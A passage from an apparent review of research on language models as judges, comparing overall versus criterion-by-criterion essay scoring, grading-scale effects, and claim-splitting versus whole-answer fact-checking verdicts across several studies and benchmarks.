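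Such a test would still not show whether the judge or the human trait scores are at fault. Kucia and colleagues had only one reference score for each essay and trait, and they acknowledge that this makes it hard to separate a judge's errors from legitimate disagreement among people. Bannò, Vydana and colleagues (2024) blame human scoring more directly. In *Can GPT-4 do L2 analytic assessment?*, they write that automated overall scoring of second-language essays has matched or even exceeded human performance, while trait scoring "inherits flaws and shortcomings from the human scoring process". One such flaw would be the habit Sadler describes of adjusting criterion scores to fit an overall impression.

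### The same items on three scales

The difference between a scale of 1 to 6 and one of 1 to 5 is easy to overlook. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of changing the scale while keeping the items and raters the same. Twelve graduate students and six language models each scored 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks (standard test sets), and raters could use fractions on every scale.

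The measure was the intraclass correlation, which, like kappa, falls when one side scores lower than the other. For two sets of scores the two measures are in fact almost the same quantity. Li and colleagues compared the average of the six models with the average of the twelve people:

| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
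| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

On the summaries, agreement fell by 0.12 when the scale changed from 0–5 to 0–10. That is more than half of the 0.21 difference between Llama 70B's keyword results on ASAP 2.0 and ELLIPSE. But 0–10 was the best scale for the chatbot answers, so no standard correction would make studies with different scales comparable.

A model's scores can also vary with the rating scale. Li and colleagues converted Mistral 7B's scores from the three scales to a common range and compared them. Agreement was 0.972 for the toxicity of statements but only 0.479 for the quality of chatbot answers. The choice of scale seems to matter most for judgments of quality, which include essay scoring.

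The study is limited as evidence about essays because it included none. Each benchmark also contributed only 25 items to the comparison with people, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Moving from 0–5 to 0–10 is a bigger change than moving from 1–5 to 1–6. And because raters could always use fractions, the study doesn't show what happens when one scale has half points and the other doesn't, as with ELLIPSE and ASAP 2.0. It does show that changing the scale alone can shift agreement enough to be mistaken for an effect of the scoring format.

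### A citation that leads elsewhere

Kucia and colleagues present their result as consistent with earlier work. They write that "several studies" have found better alignment with human raters when the task is "framed as a single overall judgment" than when it requires several scores. They cite only one paper for this, Naismith and Yao's "Automated essay scoring and the search for valid interpretations", from a 2023 workshop on language technology in education. The version published in conference proceedings has the same reference.

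The ACL Anthology, the online archive of computational linguistics research, lists 65 papers in *Proceedings of the 18th Workshop on Innovative Use of NLP* (Kochmar, Burstein and colleagues, 2023). None has that title or is by Naismith and Yao. The link in the reference leads to paper number 38, in which Mikio Oda describes a way to train grammar-correction programs. Another entry in the reference list, for a paper on the reliability of language models in essay scoring, links to a paper about software for measuring linguistic features. These errors don't affect the experiment, but they leave the claim about "several studies" without support.

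Naismith, Mulcaire and Burstein (2023), in *Automated Evaluation of Written Discourse Coherence Using GPT-4*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 score short pieces of writing from the Duolingo English Test for coherence on a six-point scale. They tested only that trait, so the paper doesn't compare one overall score with several trait scores. It is relevant mainly because GPT-4 agreed closely with human raters on coherence. Its kappa with them was 0.82 when it explained its reasoning before giving the score, 0.81 when it explained afterward and 0.78 when it gave no explanation. The differences were not significant.

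All of these figures are well above the 0.601 that Llama 70B reached for overall quality, but they come from more favorable conditions. Naismith and colleagues gave GPT-4 a detailed rubric and six scored examples, one for each level. Their sample also covered the proficiency levels about evenly, which tends to raise kappa because the scores vary more. The human scores were unusually reliable too, with a kappa of 0.93 between pairs of experts who independently scored the same 80 responses. Evidently, a trait score can agree very closely with human raters when the raters themselves agree on what the trait means.

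Like Llama, but to a lesser degree, GPT-4 was harsher on average than the human rater where their scores differed (3.17 against 3.41), and it gave fewer scores at the ends of the scale. It mentioned spelling in 43% of its explanations when its score differed from the human one, but in only 30% when they matched. Naismith and colleagues speculate that GPT-4 is oversensitive to misspellings because it processes text in fragments of words, while a person can usually see which word the writer meant. If so, a judge's harshness about form can lower a score meant to measure something else.

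### Sixty-five other studies

The wider literature does not settle the question left open by the missing paper. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, gathered 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. They recorded kappas for 38 of them, ranging from 0.00 to 0.97. They did not calculate an average because some studies report only their best result and others report dozens.

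Llama 70B's figures seem typical of those in other studies. Most of the studies reported kappas above 0.30. Llama's best results on all three collections also exceed 0.30, but none reaches 0.70, the level that testing researchers prefer before relying on automated scores. The variation among Llama's trait scores is not unusual either. In one of the studies, kappas ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompt and the data set.

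Li, Chen and colleagues observed two relevant patterns in the synthesis, but stress that they didn't test them. Agreement tended to be higher on widely used data sets such as ASAP, the older namesake of ASAP 2.0, than on essays from ordinary classrooms. This is another reason to suspect that the choice of essays contributed to the high agreement on overall scores. Agreement also tended to be higher when the judge had a detailed rubric and sample essays, which fits the results for overall scoring on ASAP 2.0 but not the drop on DREsS.

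The synthesis can't answer the main question because it doesn't report agreement separately for the 37 studies that, by its count, used trait rubrics and the 26 that used overall ones. Where a study gave a kappa for each trait, Li, Chen and colleagues recorded only the range. They list rubric type among the factors that might influence agreement but don't examine its effect. Even separate averages would have had the same weakness as the comparison of ASAP 2.0 with ELLIPSE, since the two groups of studies used different essays and raters. Only one of the 65 studies used both kinds of rubric.

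## The same texts scored both ways: essays and instruction following

Unlike Kucia and colleagues, Huynh and colleagues compared the two scoring methods on the same texts. They had two language models give both overall ratings and criterion scores to essays and chatbot answers that people had already scored both ways. They expected the models' criterion scores to agree better with human scores than their overall ratings would, because judging one quality at a time should be simpler, but they found no consistent advantage.

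Earlier work gave some reason for this expectation. Lee, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing Large Language Models' Proficiency in Zero-shot Essay Scoring*, had four models score essays on four traits, each in its own conversation, and averaged the results. On ASAP, every model's average kappa with the human overall scores was higher with this method than when the model was asked for an overall rating directly. The gain was large for Llama 2 13B (from 0.205 to 0.560) and small for ChatGPT (from 0.407 to 0.430). But only the trait method gave the models written criteria and required them to quote from the essay before scoring it. Lee and colleagues also stretched the trait averages, but not the overall ratings, to fill the human score range, so some of the gain may come from correcting severity. Huynh and colleagues avoided this problem by using Kendall's tau, which depends only on the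 order of the scores.

### The texts and the judges

The judges were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, the best judge in Kucia and colleagues' experiment. The essays came from three ASAP writing assignments, which researchers call prompts:

- Prompt 1: eighth-graders write to a newspaper about how computers affect people.
- Prompt 4: tenth-graders explain why the author of a story ends it as she does.
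- Prompt 6: tenth-graders explain why it was hard to dock airships at the Empire State Building.

ASAP has only overall scores for these essays. *ASAP++*, by Mathias and Bhattacharyya, later added the trait scores. For prompt 1, the traits are ideas, organization, word choice, sentence fluency and conventions. For the other two prompts, they are content, prompt adherence (whether the student answers the question), language (grammar and spelling) and narrativity (how well the response hangs together).

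The chatbot answers came from *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), a test of instruction following that splits each detailed instruction into yes-or-no questions. One instruction is to write ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each starting with the word "CUSTOMER" and a number, and then a two-sentence summary. It has eight questions, such as whether every review is one sentence long. Three experts read five chatbots' answers to 50 instructions, gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, and then answered the questions. This comparison is cleaner than the one for essays because the same people gave both types of score for the same requirements.

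Each judge gave overall ratings, either with and without examples or with more and fewer examples. It also gave criterion scores in a joint call, in separate calls, and in separate calls with an edited rubric. The edited rubric added three scored examples and, for the essays, background about the assignment. Huynh and colleagues weighted each possible score by the probability the model assigned to it, rather than using the score the model wrote, so a judge that puts 70% on a 4 and 30% on a 5 gives a 4.3. Such scores rarely tie, which affects several of the results.

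To test whether a difference between two conditions was significant, they resampled the texts 1,000 times, recalculated the difference each time, and checked whether the middle 95% of the results excluded zero. They report these tests for joint versus separate calls and for different numbers of examples, but not for overall ratings versus criterion scores. Small gaps between overall ratings and criterion scores could therefore be due to chance.

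### Instruction following

For the chatbot answers, the taus between judge and human scores of the same kind were:

| What the judge gave | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating, no examples | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Overall rating, three examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |
| Yes-or-no answers, separate calls | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Yes-or-no answers, separate calls with edited rubric | 0.471 | 0.426 |
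| Yes-or-no answers, joint call | 0.167 | 0.166 |

The overall rating did better for both judges, though with Llama and no examples it beat separate calls by only 0.025. Asking all the questions in one call made a much bigger difference, significantly lowering tau by about 0.3 for both judges.

Huynh and colleagues noticed that the judges strongly favored "yes" in joint calls. A uniform bias wouldn't lower tau, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so the judges must also have become worse at telling met requirements from missed ones. Agreement between the judges also fell, from a tau of 0.674 between GPT-4o and Llama in separate calls to 0.193 in joint calls.

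Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found a similar effect with two other judges, which gave yes-or-no verdicts on medical and scientific answers. Joint calls lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. They also made the smaller judge more positive, while the larger one changed less. The reference verdicts came from a majority vote of three stronger models, so accuracy here means agreement with those models, not with people.

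The human experts agreed with one another more on single requirements than on overall quality, the opposite of what one might conclude from the table. For each pair of chatbots, Qin and colleagues recorded which one each expert had scored higher, or whether the two tied. The kappa among the three experts was 0.532 using the share of yes answers and 0.284 using the overall scores.

The judges could still match the overall scores fairly well, partly because Huynh and colleagues averaged the three experts' scores, which cancels out some of the disagreement. But GPT-4o matched the scores less closely when the experts disagreed more. Its tau was 0.792 on answers where all three experts gave the same overall score, 0.559 where two did, and 0.220 where all three differed. Part of this drop may be because experts agree most readily on answers that are obviously excellent or terrible, which are also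 the easiest to rank.

### Single questions or the share of yes answers

Huynh and colleagues suggest that the yes-or-no answers did worse because the share of yes answers weights every requirement equally, while a person giving an overall score might not. This can explain the low taus in the table only if the taus were calculated from those shares.

The paper is inconsistent on this point. According to its table captions, agreement between human and judge criterion scores is calculated from single values, and the share is used only when one side is an overall score. The methods section also describes the share as a way to compare criterion scores with overall ones. On this reading, the 0.464 and 0.167 compare the judge's answer to each question with the experts' majority answer to the same question. Nothing was combined, so the aggregation rule can't explain the drop. But according to the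 discussion, the drop in these figures "may be due to the aggregation method used". The per-question reading is more likely because the captions are more specific and fit the rest of the design.

If it is right, the comparison has another problem. The version of tau that adjusts for ties is:

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / √(pairs the humans don't tie × pairs the judge doesn't tie)

Suppose the experts answered yes to 80 of 100 questions. The questions form 4,950 pairs, but the experts' answers differ in only 80 × 20 = 1,600 of them. A perfect judge would give every "yes" question a higher probability than every "no" question, so all 1,600 pairs would be concordant. If its probabilities never tie, its tau is 1,600 / √(1,600 × 4,950), or about 0.57. Even with equal numbers of yes and no answers, the maximum is about 0.71.

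An 80% share is realistic. By GPT-4's scoring, six chatbots met between 78% and 89% of the requirements across all of InFoBench. The experts' average overall scores have many more levels and therefore fewer ties, so a judge's agreement with them can get much closer to 1. GPT-4o's 0.464 on single questions may therefore be closer to its maximum than its 0.536 on overall scores is. This doesn't affect the gap between joint and separate calls in the same way, because both are compared with the same human answers.

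### The essays, prompt by prompt

For the essays, the overall ratings below come from prompts with the full set of 10 to 18 examples. The other columns give the lowest and highest tau among the traits.

| Essay prompt and judge | Overall rating | Traits, separate calls | Traits, joint call | Traits, edited rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, GPT-4o | 0.437 | 0.362–0.497 | 0.388–0.464 | 0.472–0.554 |
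| 1, Llama | 0.576 | 0.491–0.559 | 0.477–0.559 | 0.487–0.552 |
| 4, GPT-4o | 0.695 | 0.627–0.673 | 0.595–0.696 | 0.639–0.698 |
| 4, Llama | 0.700 | 0.630–0.698 | 0.573–0.693 | 0.621–0.701 |
| 6, GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.524–0.610 | 0.510–0.652 | 0.546–0.676 |
| 6, Llama | 0.666 | 0.542–0.680 | 0.496–0.648 | 0.547–0.694 |

On prompt 1, GPT-4o agreed better with people on four of the five traits, all but conventions, than on overall quality, in both separate and joint calls. With the edited rubric, agreement was higher on all five traits than on overall quality. On prompts 4 and 6, agreement was higher on overall quality than on any trait in separate calls, and than on any trait except content in joint calls.

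Huynh and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of the overall rubrics. The rubric for prompt 1 requires the judge to weigh several features of the essay at once, while those for prompts 4 and 6 are simpler. If they are right, scoring each criterion separately helps when the overall rubric is complicated and otherwise adds complexity.

Llama's results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. It had the same complicated rubric for prompt 1, yet its overall rating did better than every trait score in every condition. GPT-4o's poor overall ratings on these essays therefore still need explaining. Another OpenAI model may have the same difficulty. Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, compared models' scores with the human trait scores for prompt 1 and found correlations of 0.59 to 0.61 for Llama but only 0.33 to 0.36 for ChatGPT. Three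 prompts are also too few to isolate the effect of complexity, since they differ in the type of essay, the students' age and the scale.

Both judges did worst on the traits that cover grammar and spelling (conventions in prompt 1 and language in prompts 4 and 6), whichever way they gave the trait scores. On ELLIPSE, severity caused most of the low kappa for grammar. Severity doesn't affect tau, so here the judges and the human raters ranked the essays differently.

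Huynh and colleagues noticed that in joint calls for prompts 4 and 6, agreement falls from the first trait to the third (language) and rises again on the fourth. They suggest that a trait's position in the prompt may matter, or that judges may be worse at scoring language. The separate calls favor the second explanation, because agreement also dips at language when each trait is scored alone and position can't have an effect.

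Joint calls hurt the essay scores much less than the yes-or-no answers. For Llama, separate calls were significantly better on 11 of the 13 traits. GPT-4o was significantly better with separate calls on six traits and with joint calls on four. The loss from a joint call never exceeded 0.06. The number of criteria can hardly explain this difference between essays and chatbot answers, since InFoBench averages 4.5 questions per instruction and the essays have four or five traits. A more likely reason is that essays that are strong on one trait tend to be strong on the others. If a judge's impression of the ideas affects its organization score, that score will often still be about right. But a chatbot that wrote exactly ten reviews may or may not have kept each to one sentence, so the answer to one question is a poor guide to the next.

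### Human trait scores that lean on the overall score

The human scores may partly explain the low agreement on conventions. ASAP's raters had to ignore conventions on prompt 1, while *ASAP++* scores them separately. ASAP's rubric includes awareness of the audience, which *ASAP++* leaves out.

The way Mathias and Bhattacharyya collected the trait scores further complicates the comparison. One annotator scored each essay. If a trait score was two or more points away from either original rater's overall score, another annotator scored the essay, and the score closest to the overall scores became the final one.

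Suppose raters who ignored the school-hours essay's grammar gave it an overall score of 5. An annotator then accurately gives it a 2 for conventions. The three-point gap sends the essay to a second annotator, who gives it a 4, and the 4 becomes the official score. A judge that gives it a 2 now appears to be off by two points. This procedure builds in the adjustment that Sadler saw teachers make.

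Kundu and Barbosa found that the human conventions scores on prompt 1 correlate with the overall scores at 0.62 to 0.63, almost as strongly as the other traits do. That is high for a quality the overall raters were supposed to ignore. The replacement rule can't fully explain this, because only about a sixth of the essays needed a second annotator. Students who spell well may also argue well, and the raters may have failed to ignore the errors.

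The overall scores for prompt 1 are also averages of two trained raters, while each trait score usually comes from one annotator. The trait scores are therefore probably noisier, which would lower any judge's agreement with them.

### Predicting the human overall score

The comparisons so far match each type of judge score with the same type of human score. An appendix to the paper also compares both types with a common target, and that comparison depends on the aggregation rules.

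For the essays, the rule was Pareto dominance, which Huynh and colleagues chose because the two rubrics don't match. But a rule that lets a lower score on any one trait block a win works badly with scores that have decimals:

| | Ideas | Organization | Conventions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, essay A | 5 | 4 | 3 | A beats B |
| Human, essay B | 4 | 3 | 3 | |
| Judge, essay A | 4.8 | 4.1 | 2.9 | Undecided |
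| Judge, essay B | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.0 | |

The judge clearly prefers essay A, but a difference of 0.1 on conventions leaves the pair undecided. If the scores were averaged, A would win by 3.9 to 3.4. The rule also lets the conventions score prevent any verdict, although the human raters were supposed to ignore conventions in their overall score.

Each chatbot answer's score was the share of questions answered yes. A chatbot that writes ten perfect hotel reviews but forgets the summary fails three of the eight questions, on the summary's presence, length and content, and scores 5/8. A chatbot that includes the summary but leaves out the "CUSTOMER" labels and makes every review two sentences long fails two questions and scores 6/8. A person might well prefer the first answer, even though it scores lower.

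The taus with the human overall score were:

| Texts and judge | Judge's overall rating | Combined, separate calls | Combined, joint call | Combined, edited rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, GPT-4o | 0.437 | 0.279 | 0.271 | 0.401 |
| Prompt 1, Llama | 0.576 | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.470 |
| Prompt 4, GPT-4o | 0.695 | 0.669 | 0.668 | 0.682 |
| Prompt 4, Llama | 0.700 | 0.710 | 0.674 | 0.707 |
| Prompt 6, GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.585 | 0.595 | 0.644 |
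| Prompt 6, Llama | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.592 | 0.671 |
| Chatbot answers, GPT-4o | 0.536 | 0.474 | 0.340 | 0.459 |
| Chatbot answers, Llama | 0.470 | 0.421 | 0.183 | 0.424 |

The overall rating beat the combined scores from separate calls in seven of eight cases. The edited rubric has three examples, so the fairer comparison is with overall ratings that also had three. In that comparison, the overall rating won five times, lost twice and tied once. Its largest leads were on the chatbot answers, 0.126 for GPT-4o and 0.154 for Llama.

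On prompt 1, GPT-4o ranked essays better on most single traits than on overall quality, but its combined trait scores predicted the human overall score worse than its own overall rating did. The mismatched rubrics and the strict Pareto dominance rule, which Huynh and colleagues describe as giving a lower bound on agreement, could easily explain this. Lee and colleagues averaged trait scores on the same collection and found the opposite, though with weaker models and the extra help described above. Averaging GPT-4o's and Llama's trait scores would show how much of the gap comes from the rule.

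There is independent evidence that equal weights are a problem for the chatbot answers. Ziems, Zhang and Jiang (2024), in *TOWER*, had four students rank InFoBench questions by importance. Their rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.74, so they largely agreed on which requirements matter most. Ziems and colleagues then had GPT-4 Turbo arrange each instruction's questions in a tree, with the most basic at the top, and gave each question a weight of 1 divided by its level. Whether a text is a letter at all might count for 1, and whether the letter is warm and supportive for 1/2. When the weighted and unweighted shares differed most about which answer was better, people preferred the answer with the higher weighted share 68% of the time. The aggregation explanation is therefore plausible for the common-target results, though it probably doesn't apply to the like-with-like figures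 that Huynh and colleagues offered it for.

### Do judges agree with themselves?

The same data show how closely each rater's overall scores match their own combined criterion scores. On essay prompts 1, 4 and 6, the human taus were 0.591, 0.656 and 0.681. The judges' taus were higher. In separate calls, GPT-4o reached 0.756, 0.838 and 0.781, and Llama reached 0.685, 0.854 and 0.803. Huynh and colleagues take this as a sign that a judge understands essay quality consistently across both rubrics.

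A halo effect would produce the same result. If one impression drives all of a judge's trait scores, the essay it prefers overall will usually score higher on every trait, and Pareto dominance will decide most pairs in that essay's favor. So we can't tell from a high tau whether the judge assessed the traits separately and combined them sensibly or repeated one impression in every score.

Huynh and colleagues point out that the comparison with people is also unfair for the essays, because different people gave the overall and trait scores. For the chatbot answers, the same experts gave both, and the gap mostly disappears. The tau between the experts' overall scores and their share of yes answers was 0.534 (0.551 where the paper reports Llama's results), compared with 0.640 for GPT-4o and 0.531 for Llama in separate calls. In joint calls, both judges were less consistent than the experts,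 at 0.455 and 0.285. GPT-4o's overall ratings matched the experts' share of yes answers about as well as the experts' own overall scores did, with a tau of 0.541.

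## Checking an answer against a reference: whole-answer verdicts and claim-by-claim verdicts

Judges also check facts, for example by comparing a chatbot's answers with reference answers. The judge can give one verdict on the whole answer, or it can break one of the two texts into claims, check each one and then give its verdict. Unlike criteria such as organization, which apply to any essay, claims come from a particular text, so the judge's designer has to decide whether to split the answer or the reference.

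In a 2026 experiment, a researcher tested how much this decision matters. In every design, the judge ended by labeling each answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported by the reference, so the same correct labels applied to all designs. The researcher had built the answers to be complete, incomplete or wrong, and the correct labels came from that construction rather than from human ratings.

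### Four designs

Suppose someone asks when the town library opens:

> Reference: The library opens at eight on weekdays and at ten on Saturdays, and is closed on Sundays.
>
> Answer: The library opens at eight on weekdays and at ten on Saturdays.

The correct label is "partially supported", because the answer leaves out Sundays. The four designs handle it like this:

| Design | What the judge does | What it finds |
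|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | Lists the answer's claims and looks for each in the reference | Weekdays and Saturdays are both supported |
| Judge the whole answer | Compares the two texts using a rubric that includes correctness and completeness | It may or may not notice that Sundays are missing |
| Split the reference | Lists the reference's claims and looks for each in the answer | Weekdays and Saturdays are covered, Sundays are missing |
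| Split both | Makes both lists | Both of the answer's claims are supported, and one reference claim is missing |

Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports, here 2/2. Completeness, which researchers usually call recall, is the share of the reference's claims that the answer covers, here 2/3. If the answer also included an unsupported claim about free parking, precision would fall to 2/3 and completeness would stay the same.

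The judge did all of this in a single call. It used its own judgment to choose a label based on the lists, without a formula.

### Results on three question sets

The researcher took 200 questions from each of three benchmarks. TruthfulQA has questions that invite popular misconceptions, ASQA has ambiguous questions whose full answers cover several readings, and QAMPARI has questions with many correct answers. The researcher made two rows from each question, for 400 rows per benchmark. The answer in the first row copied the reference word for word. For TruthfulQA, the second row had a wrong answer, typically a misconception. For ASQA and QAMPARI, it had an answer containing only half of the benchmark's short answers for that question.

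Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite judged every row with all four designs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the first two. Every combination recognized at least 94% of the copied references as supported, so the designs differ mainly on the other rows. The table shows the percentage of those rows that each judge labeled correctly:

| Rows and judge | Split the answer | Whole answer | Split the reference | Split both |
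|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, incomplete: Opus | 55.5 | 70.0 | 95.0 | 80.0 |
| ASQA, incomplete: GPT-4.1 | 16.0 | 46.5 | 87.0 | 61.0 |
| ASQA, incomplete: Gemini | 12.5 | 45.5 | 74.5 | 52.0 |
| ASQA, incomplete: Sonnet | 43.0 | 62.0 | – | – |
| QAMPARI, incomplete: Opus | 95.0 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 96.5 |
| QAMPARI, incomplete: GPT-4.1 | 86.5 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| QAMPARI, incomplete: Gemini | 90.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
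| QAMPARI, incomplete: Sonnet | 92.5 | 99.0 | – | – |
| TruthfulQA, wrong: Opus | 95.0 | 94.0 | 97.0 | 96.0 |
| TruthfulQA, wrong: GPT-4.1 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| TruthfulQA, wrong: Gemini | 93.0 | 87.0 | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| TruthfulQA, wrong: Sonnet | 95.0 | 89.0 | – | – |

On all 400 ASQA rows, the whole-answer verdict was 7.25 to 15.5 points more accurate than splitting the answer. Splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than the whole-answer verdict. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, splitting the reference did better than the whole-answer verdict on 84 questions and worse on one.

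Splitting both the reference and the answer into claims did worse on ASQA than splitting only the reference, although it produces the same list of missing claims. Perhaps a long list of supported claims makes the judge more likely to give a favorable verdict. On QAMPARI, where both texts are plain lists, a missing item is easy to spot and the whole-answer verdict was already almost perfect.

On TruthfulQA, claim-by-claim verdicts did as well as whole-answer verdicts or better, and significantly better for two of the four judges. For a question about which side of the road you have to drive on, the reference was that it depends on the country, and the answer was the right side. Opus correctly rated this answer unsupported when it split it into claims, but "partially supported" when it judged it whole. When an answer makes one false claim and leaves out nothing important, checking its claims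 is enough.

Splitting the answer also costs more when answers are long, because providers charge by the token (a word or piece of a word). For Opus and GPT-4.1, splitting the answer used 65 to 77 more tokens per call than the whole-answer verdict on ASQA and 256 to 293 more on QAMPARI, where the judge had to copy out long lists. On TruthfulQA, it used 8 to 28 fewer. Splitting the reference took 28–29% more tokens than the whole-answer verdict on ASQA, and 63–69% more on QAMPARI for almost no gain.

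### Why omissions are hard to see

Splitting an answer into claims can't show what the answer leaves out. One ASQA question asks when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. The reference gives July 1923 and adds that work on the arch began in October 1928. The answer gives only the 1923 date. When Opus split the answer into claims, it found the date correct and called the answer supported. When it split the reference instead, one of the claims was about the arch, and Opus found that the answer didn't include it.

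Language models seem to have a more general difficulty with missing text. *AbsenceBench* (2025), a test of whether models notice omissions, found that models do poorly at this but improve substantially when placeholders mark the gaps. The proposed explanation is that attention, the mechanism by which a model relates one piece of text to another, has nothing to act on where text is missing. A claim taken from the reference works a little like a placeholder, because it gives the judge something specific to look for.

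Clinical notes are a harder test because the judge has no short reference answer. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave judges a transcript of a medical consultation and a note summarizing it. They made flawed copies of accurate notes by removing, adding or altering one fact. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed copy below the original, counting ties as half, so random guessing would score 0.5.

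Eight versions of a whole-note judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Telling the judge to check for missing information as well as errors raised the omission score by 0.04 to 0.08. On a separate subset, a method that listed the facts in the transcript and looked for each one in the note averaged 0.79, while the best whole-note judge scored 0.53 to 0.65 over three runs.

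The benefit came from having specific facts to check. Splitting the judgment into general criteria, such as completeness, doesn't provide those facts and didn't have the same effect. G-Eval, which scores several named qualities by asking an open question about each, reached only 0.57 on omissions.

Even the better methods missed most omissions. Without an original to compare against, the fact-listing method flagged 24.6% of notes with a missing fact and 2.7% of complete ones. People may not be especially weak at catching omissions, as the judges are. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

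### Wording and output format

The ASQA result doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the answer, because the two prompts also gave the judge different standards. The whole-answer prompt included completeness, but the first answer-splitting prompt, which the researcher used for the main results, didn't mention it.

The researcher tested three wordings of each design on 50 ASQA rows. Opus was right on 78% of rows with each answer-splitting prompt, including the second, which mentioned completeness, and on 88% to 94% with the whole-answer prompts. Sonnet was right on 76% with the answer-splitting prompt that mentioned completeness, 72% with one that didn't, and 88% with both whole-answer prompts tested. So failing to mention completeness doesn't seem to explain much of the gap. But with the second prompt, the judge still had to work through the answer's own claims, and the output form had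 a place for unsupported claims but none for missing ones.

A further check suggests that the output form matters. The researcher told the judge to assess the whole answer without splitting it, but to fill in a form with the answer-splitting design's headings, such as "supported claims" and "unsupported claims". On the same 50 rows, the results were:

| Judge | Split the answer | Whole answer, answer-splitting form | Whole answer, usual form |
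|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 78% | 80% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 62% | 72% |

Changing the form reduced the whole-answer verdict's lead over answer splitting by 8 of 10 points for Opus and 10 of 14 for GPT-4.1. These reductions amount to four or five rows, so they could easily be smaller in a larger sample. If they held up, most of the lead would come from what the judge has to write before its verdict. Letting the judges write up to 512 tokens instead of 128 didn't close the gap, so a lack of space doesn't explain the lead.

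### When a person assigns the labels

All of these accuracy figures depend on calling an answer incomplete whenever it omits something in the reference, and people may be less strict. The researcher labeled 60 rows, 20 from each benchmark, and agreed with the constructed label on 51. All nine disagreements were on ASQA, where the researcher considered nine of the ten answers labeled incomplete to be fully supported.

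For example, one question asks who killed the man in *Thelma & Louise*. The answer names the character and the actress, but the constructed label counts it as incomplete because the reference also describes the shooting. But the researcher did accept the constructed labels for all ten half-lists from QAMPARI, apparently because leaving out half of a list seems worse than leaving out background.

The choice of labels changed the order of the designs. The table shows how many of the 60 rows each judge got right:

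| Judge | Labels | Split the answer | Whole answer | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Constructed | 53 | 55 | 59 |
| Opus | Researcher's | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Constructed | 49 | 50 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 | Researcher's | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini | Constructed | 48 | 50 | 55 |
| Gemini | Researcher's | 55 | 53 | 52 |

The whole-answer verdict beat answer splitting for every judge under the constructed labels but lost to it for every judge under the researcher's labels. Splitting the reference went from best to worst with the same change of labels. The leads between the whole-answer verdict and answer splitting are only one or two rows, and the researcher assigned the second set of labels alone, possibly knowing the constructed ones. This is too little evidence to say which design people would agree with more, but it does show that the main result depends on how much an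 answer is allowed to leave out.

The abstract of an earlier version of the paper presented a check against human annotations as confirming the whole-answer verdict's lead. In that check, the researcher changed only the nine disputed labels and recalculated accuracy over all 400 ASQA rows. Even if answer splitting had gained all nine rows and the whole-answer verdict had lost all nine, the lead would have shrunk by only 18/400, or 4.5 points. The smallest lead was 7.25 points, so the check could not have reversed the order. The current version scores the judges on only the 60 rows that the researcher labeled, which revealed the reversal.

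If the researcher's nine-in-ten rate held for all 200 incomplete ASQA answers, the order of the three methods would probably reverse on the full set too. Opus would be right on about 46% of those 200 answers when splitting the answer, 34% when judging it whole and 14% when splitting the reference. These figures assume that Opus called every answer either supported or partially supported, and that it was equally likely to call an answer supported whichever label the researcher would have given. The estimate extrapolates from only ten answers, but it shows how much the result could depend on the labels.

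Results were also less clear-cut on answers that models actually wrote. Two Claude models answered 50 ASQA questions, and the researcher made a shortened version of each answer. Over these 200 rows, the whole-answer verdict scored higher than answer splitting for all three judges (47.5% to 44% for Opus, 56.5% to 38% for GPT-4.1 and 61.5% to 51.5% for Gemini). Splitting the reference scored 48.5%, 49% and 56%, which is below the whole-answer verdict for GPT-4.1 and Gemini. It labeled only 19% to 36% of the unshortened answers correctly, probably because even a good answer rarely includes everything in the reference. The labels are poor, though, because a quarter of the "shortened" answers were the original answer with an extra period.

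Fox and colleagues had the same problem with clinical notes. One of their methods checked each note for about 62 facts from the transcript and flagged the note if any were missing. It flagged 98.7% of the good notes, because doctors reasonably leave out some of what a patient says.

One remedy is to decide beforehand which facts matter. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) describes an approach in which people list "nuggets", small pieces of information that an answer might contain, and rate each by importance, for example as must-have or should-have. The judge only has to decide whether the answer expresses each nugget. For the *Thelma & Louise* question, the killer's name would be a must-have, and the details of the shooting might not be on the list.

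More human labels would help, but people also disagree about support. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), human judges and GPT-4o decided whether a source passage supported each sentence of an answer. They gave the same label 56% of the time when the people started from scratch, and 72% when the people edited labels the model had suggested. Where the two disagreed, another human judge agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the first person. These labels also cover only what a sentence says, not what it omits, so a judge that did well on them could still do badly on ASQA's.

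### Legal experts who scored answers both ways

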